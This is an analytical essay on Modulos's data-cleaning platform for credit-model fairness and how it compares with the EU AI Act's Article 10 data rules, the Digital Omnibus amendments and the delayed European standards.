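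Bias often comes from missing records rather than false ones. Elena Maran, the company's financial services specialist, gives the example of a bank with few records on women because fewer women had jobs in the past and so fewer qualified for loans. Another bank might have lent only to its own country's nationals. A ranking of a bank's records cannot include loans it never made. At most, it can show which existing records are most useful, so that the bank can look for more like them.

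Maran's article introduces a video in which she and Schawinski explain how the data-centric approach could reduce gender bias in personal loans while keeping decisions accurate. This is one of the few places where Schawinski himself presents the method, although the written claims are Maran's and she gives no figures. Bruderer describes a similar example from a company webinar. The first models were accurate but failed equalized odds for gender. The platform identified the records that hurt this measure, and "cleaning and/or removing" them gradually made the model fairer. Bruderer does not report the size of the gap before or after, how many records the staff removed, or whether those records were wrong, so the example illustrates the product's purpose but provides little evidence that it worked.

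In a company white paper, *Revolutionizing Retail Credit Risk Management*, Maran (2023) compared the platform with a conventional way of building a credit model. She used 1,000 customer records from an unnamed source, and 44% of the customers had defaulted. The conventional method sorts each variable into categories, discards most variables through statistical tests, and fits a logistic regression to the four to six that typically remain. Maran ran the comparison on an error-free file and on a "dirty" one with missing values, outliers and incorrect entries. The table shows how the platform's results differed from the conventional method's.

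| Comparison | Accuracy | Good loans made | Bad loans made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file, model chosen on the platform | +10% | +21% | −37% |
| Clean file, logistic regression for both | +7% | +21% | −5% |
| Dirty file | +13% | +35% | −6% |

If the first file was free of errors, correcting errors can't explain the gains there. Maran attributes the difference between the two logistic regressions to the choice of variables, since the conventional method had thrown out useful ones such as the length of the customer's relationship with the bank. Most of the fall in bad loans disappeared when both methods used the same type of model, so a better model accounted for a large part of the benefit on this file, an odd result for a paper arguing that data quality matters most.

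The best evidence for cleaning is that the platform's model went from 67% accuracy on the dirty file to 83.5% after staff followed the cleaning recommendations. This large improvement came from changing the data, but Maran doesn't say how many records changed, how many of those the staff deleted, or whether the final accuracy was measured on uncleaned records. The test also used one small dataset and one baseline, both chosen by the seller, so luck could have played a large part. The abstract gives the largest reduction in losses as 8%, which matches none of the reductions in bad loans in the body of the paper.

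The white paper reports no measure of fairness, although the records included each customer's age, sex and marital status. A bank therefore can't tell from the paper whether the cleaning reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference.

Maran and Severini also worked with researchers at a university institute in Turin on a conference paper, *Toward a cost-effective fairness-aware ML lifecycle* (Bussi, Basso and colleagues, 2023). The paper recommends equalized odds as the fairness measure for consumer lending, describes scoring each record's contribution to it, and suggests guided data cleaning as an inexpensive way to reduce bias. It is a position paper and has no experiment. It advises developers to check for biases that arise during model training, which conflicts with the unsigned Modulos article's claim that models are simply a reflection of the data.

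### Removing records to improve a score

The lending example raises a problem with the method. When a user asks for a better equalized odds score, the software lists the records that lower it, and deleting those records may well raise the score even if they are accurate.

Suppose some women in a bank's file really did default, and deleting their records leads the model to approve more women. More women who would repay now get loans, and the gap in true positive rates closes. But the model has also lost accurate information about which women are likely to default, so it may approve more women who will. The bank then loses money, and the women who default get worse credit records. If the validation data is sound, this should show up in the false positive rate, which equalized odds includes.

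The score offers no protection if people also delete records from the validation data. For example, a model might approve 90% of the men who would repay but only 35 of the 50 women who would, or 70%. If somebody deletes the records of 11 of the 15 women the model wrongly refuses, the rate for women rises to 35 out of 39, or just under 90%. The reported gap almost disappears, even though the model approves no more women than before.

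Low-valued records may also come from people who are unusual. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the value of patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. They found no sign that the records were wrong. Across all the centres, older patients were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that such differences explain the negative value. Deleting the Nottingham data might improve predictions on average while removing the model's information about patients there. The same could happen to any small group whose finances differ from those of most borrowers.

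Mistaken deletions are probably less dangerous than mistaken corrections. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, leaving out a whole group usually did less harm than giving its members false labels. A reviewer who is unsure about a record should therefore be especially reluctant to change its label.

Modulos answers that its software only makes recommendations. Bruderer writes that domain experts, "who know their data best", decide which ones are appropriate. This is a reasonable division of work, and it would prevent many bad deletions if the experts had time to investigate each record. It works best for data such as a photograph of a faulty machine part, where an engineer can look again and check the label. For an old loan, even an expert who knows the data well needs the payment history. The experts may also be the colleagues who made the original entries, or they may be under pressure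 to reach the target score. A bank could guard against these problems by requiring evidence that a record is false before anyone changes it, and by testing the final model on independently checked loans that nobody had edited to improve the score.

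## The EU AI Act's data rules and Modulos's move to AI governance

European law will soon make some of these checks compulsory. The EU AI Act sets strict duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that score individuals' credit, and one of its articles is entirely about data. In the unsigned part of its 2022 launch release, as MarTech Series reproduced it, Modulos called "high quality, complete and fair" training data a key requirement of the coming Act and presented its platform as a way to meet that requirement.

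The company was less sure what the Act would require on fairness. In its article on consumer lending, Modulos predicted that the Act would "explicitly include fairness" as a requirement for high-risk systems. In its article on fairness and the Act, Modulos was surprised that the text did not explicitly mention fairness. The second description better fits the adopted data rules in Article 10, which refers to bias and to discrimination that EU law already prohibits but never uses the word "fair".

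### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. If a system involves no trained model, only its test data has to comply. In the law thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) notes that these duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it into use under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider, while one that buys a model is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

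The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a credit model trained on loan data from one country may not be acceptable in another. The Commission's summary above the legal text leaves out "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule look stricter than it is.

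The draft preamble that Modulos quoted did not contain those words. It called for data to be "sufficiently relevant, representative and free of errors and complete". A strict reader could have taken this as a demand for perfect data, although "sufficiently" may have applied to the whole list. The final preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, resolves this ambiguity by adding the same qualification as Article 10. It also makes clear that the standard covers labels. Lawmakers thus accepted that a system can be good enough to sell even if its data contains some errors, whereas Schawinski said that flawed data "can't" produce an accurate and trustworthy model.

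Providers must also examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce such biases.

### A lender checks its model for gender bias

Suppose a bank has built a credit model and wants to know whether it disadvantages women. Article 10 lists eight matters that the bank's data governance must cover. For each one, the table gives a question the bank might ask and shows how much a ranking of harmful records, such as the one Modulos sold, would help answer it.

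| Matter listed in Article 10 | A question for the bank | Help from the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | Which outcome should the model predict? | None |
| Collection and origin of the data | Who recorded these loans, and why? | Some, if the worst records share a source |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Which entries are wrong? | Considerable, because staff know where to look first |
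| Assumptions about what the data measures | Does "defaulted" mean the same for every customer? | Little |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Are there enough loans to women? | Little |
| Examination for bias | Which records contribute to a gap between men and women? | Considerable |
| Measures against bias | What would narrow the gap? | Some, but staff must check whether the records are false |
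| Gaps and shortcomings | Who is missing from the file? | Little |

The ranking is most useful for finding suspicious records in the bank's existing data. Modulos also wrote that its platform logged every change to the data and its effect on the model, which would help the bank explain its corrections to an auditor.

Much of the rest requires judgment about lending. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness failed because of its design choices and assumptions. Article 10 requires providers to consider both, so data governance under the Act covers much more than data cleaning.

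The Article also calls for special attention where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in lending. If a model refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it, the bank has no repayment to record, so the next model's training data won't show that she was creditworthy.

Deleting records could even create a legal problem. If the bank removes accurate records of women who defaulted to improve its equalized odds score, the file becomes less complete and probably less representative. Article 10 does not forbid deletion, but the bank would need a better reason than improving its score.

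### Sensitive data and the Digital Omnibus

To compare men and women, the bank has to know each customer's gender. It can use this information under ordinary data protection rules, because gender is not among the "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, that EU law protects most strictly. A bank that wants to check for ethnic bias therefore needs data that privacy law restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict under the Act's original wording.

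That wording, in the fifth paragraph of Article 10, let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, deleted the paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The conditions appear in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The use must be strictly necessary, and the provider must:

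- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms
- control and document who has access
- keep other parties from receiving or seeing the data
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why the use was necessary

The main change is that Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of AI systems that are not high-risk. A bank that bought its credit model can now test it for ethnic bias using its own customers' data, but Article 4a does not require it to. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the political agreement reinstated the strict necessity test, so the permission is still meant to be an exception.

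The ban on access by other parties matters for companies such as Modulos. A bank could probably run bias-checking software on its own computers, but it would risk breaking the rule if it uploaded data on customers' ethnic origin to a platform whose operator could see it.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Providers may use sensitive data under Article 4a before those dates to prepare for the duties.

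### Article 10 sets no fairness measure

Suppose the bank finds that its model approves 90% of the men who would repay and 84% of the women who would. Article 10 doesn't specify whether a six-point gap is too large, or whether this is the right gap to measure. The lender with groups A and B could truthfully report either no gap in equalized odds or an approval ratio of only 72%.

Deman criticises the Act for leaving "bias" undefined, although the word means different things in statistics and psychology. The Act's article on risk management requires providers to test a system against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but lets providers choose any that suit the system's purpose. A bank could therefore pick a measure its model is likely to pass, if it can defend the choice.

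Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that lawmakers have left difficult moral questions to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the authority to settle such questions themselves, but if they wait for companies, campaigners and governments to agree, they may never finish. The standards could also end up too vague to be useful, or too rigid for the many different uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that technical experts can keep up with a fast-moving field better than legislators can, and that it is easier to criticise this arrangement than to propose a better one.

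Modulos's article on fairness offered a possible defence of the Act. Each of the 27 member states has its own concepts of fairness and non-discrimination, so the company thought no single definition could suit them all and expected national laws to provide practical guidance. Deman similarly regards the Act as a product-safety law that deals with technical bias and leaves the definition of discrimination to existing equality law. Under equality law, a finding of discrimination also depends on whether the unequal treatment has an objective and reasonable justification, which no fixed percentage can settle.

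This is a good reason not to write one definition of fairness into the Act, but a weaker reason to specify no measures at all. EU law already prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in every member state, and Article 10 refers to that law. Lawmakers could have required every credit provider to report the same few measures, such as approval and error rates for each group, and left courts to judge the results.

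### The missing standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are now responsible for the details. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards covering dataset quality and ways of detecting bias. Such standards are voluntary, but companies that follow an officially recognised one get a "presumption of conformity", as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities assume these companies meet the legal duties the standard covers.

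The two standards that matter most to the bank were still drafts in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. They are prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance, and prEN 18283, on managing bias. By then the committee had published EN 18286, a standard on quality management for the Act. It had also approved a technical report on data governance and a specification on treating unwanted bias, but Davis and Schmidt stress that neither is a full standard.

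The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked work includes datasets and bias, and that critics think a smaller group of drafters weakens the principle of consensus.

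The draft on datasets will define ways to measure whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. That should help the bank with its records. The draft on bias may not settle which fairness measure to use. Its scope, published in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system, so the bank might still have to decide for itself what counts as unwanted. The draft also covers bias from the design of the algorithm, which evidently conflicts with the view in the Modulos article that models simply reflect their data.

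Schawinski is an expert on the committee that writes these standards, and his company sells help with complying with them. Such overlap is common in standardisation, which relies on people from industry, but it makes openness about the experts more important. A complainant to the European Ombudsman raised the issue of the range of experts on the committee and asked the Commission for documents on their affiliations. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

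### Data as one duty among several

Even perfect data would not make the bank's model lawful. Article 10 is one of seven articles, from 9 to 15, that set the main technical requirements for high-risk systems. The other six require the bank to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- keep technical documentation
- have the system record events automatically
- give deployers clear information
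- arrange for human oversight
- make the system accurate, robust and secure

The number of articles is a poor measure of the work each involves, and the bank might well spend most of its time on data. But unlike Schawinski in 2022, the Act does not put data first. Risk management comes closer to being the central duty, because there the provider decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Deman also argues that Article 10 aims mostly to prevent bias before launch and has limited means of dealing with bias that develops later. A credit model trained on sound data could become unfair when the economy changes, and the bank would need monitoring to notice.

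### How Modulos changed its product

Compliance was a selling point for Modulos from the start, and after 2022 it became the product. On its startup.ch profile, Modulos still promises that its data-centric approach will make it easier for companies to meet new legal requirements.

Modulos's public descriptions had shifted to AI governance by 4 September 2024, when it announced Simone Severini's appointment as chief revenue officer. In the announcement, Modulos (2024) described its purpose as helping organisations "navigate AI regulatory landscapes", and Schawinski spoke of helping them "build effective AI governance". On 28 February 2025, Modulos (2025) called itself a pioneer in AI governance and described a platform of tools and AI agents that help organisations implement, monitor and maintain AI systems. In July 2025, it raised 8.7 million Swiss francs to expand this platform.

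Modulos's current page about the AI Act lists checking training data for bias as one of the duties for a loan-scoring system. This is a compliance task to complete and document, whereas the 2022 platform identified individual records for staff to correct. The announcements of September 2024 and February 2025 do not mention ranking records, finding wrong labels or cleaning data. The platform may still include these functions, but they are no longer the main features Modulos advertises.

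Modulos still uses the older language in its *Code of Responsible AI*, an undated statement of principles on a page that now promotes the governance platform. The Code describes the company's mission as helping businesses find "errors, noise, and bias in their data". Its five principles are representative and high-quality data, fairness, accuracy, avoiding bias, and non-discrimination. None covers human oversight or documentation, so the company probably wrote the Code before its move to AI governance. According to the Code, bias can also arise at different points in the life of an AI system, which is a more accurate account than the one in the company's article on fairness.

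Schawinski is not known to have explained publicly why Modulos changed its product, so any explanation is an inference. In the announcements of September 2024 and February 2025, he comments on two senior appointments and describes the company's aims, but does not say why it moved away from data cleaning.

The most likely reason for Modulos's move is commercial. A company facing seven sets of requirements will probably pay more for help with all of them than for a tool that deals with part of one. The Act's preamble lets companies meet their data duties with help from outside firms that offer certified compliance services (Holistic AI, *Recital 67*). There also seems to be demand for such help. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) reports a survey of more than 180 people who work with data in the EU. It found important gaps between current practice and what regulators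 expect, and a need for better cooperation between technical and legal staff.

Another likely reason is that many companies now use AI models that someone else trained. A bank that buys a language model for customer service has no training records to rank or correct, but it still has to know what the system does, who is responsible for it and which rules apply. Governance software can help that bank, while the 2022 platform would have had little data to work with.
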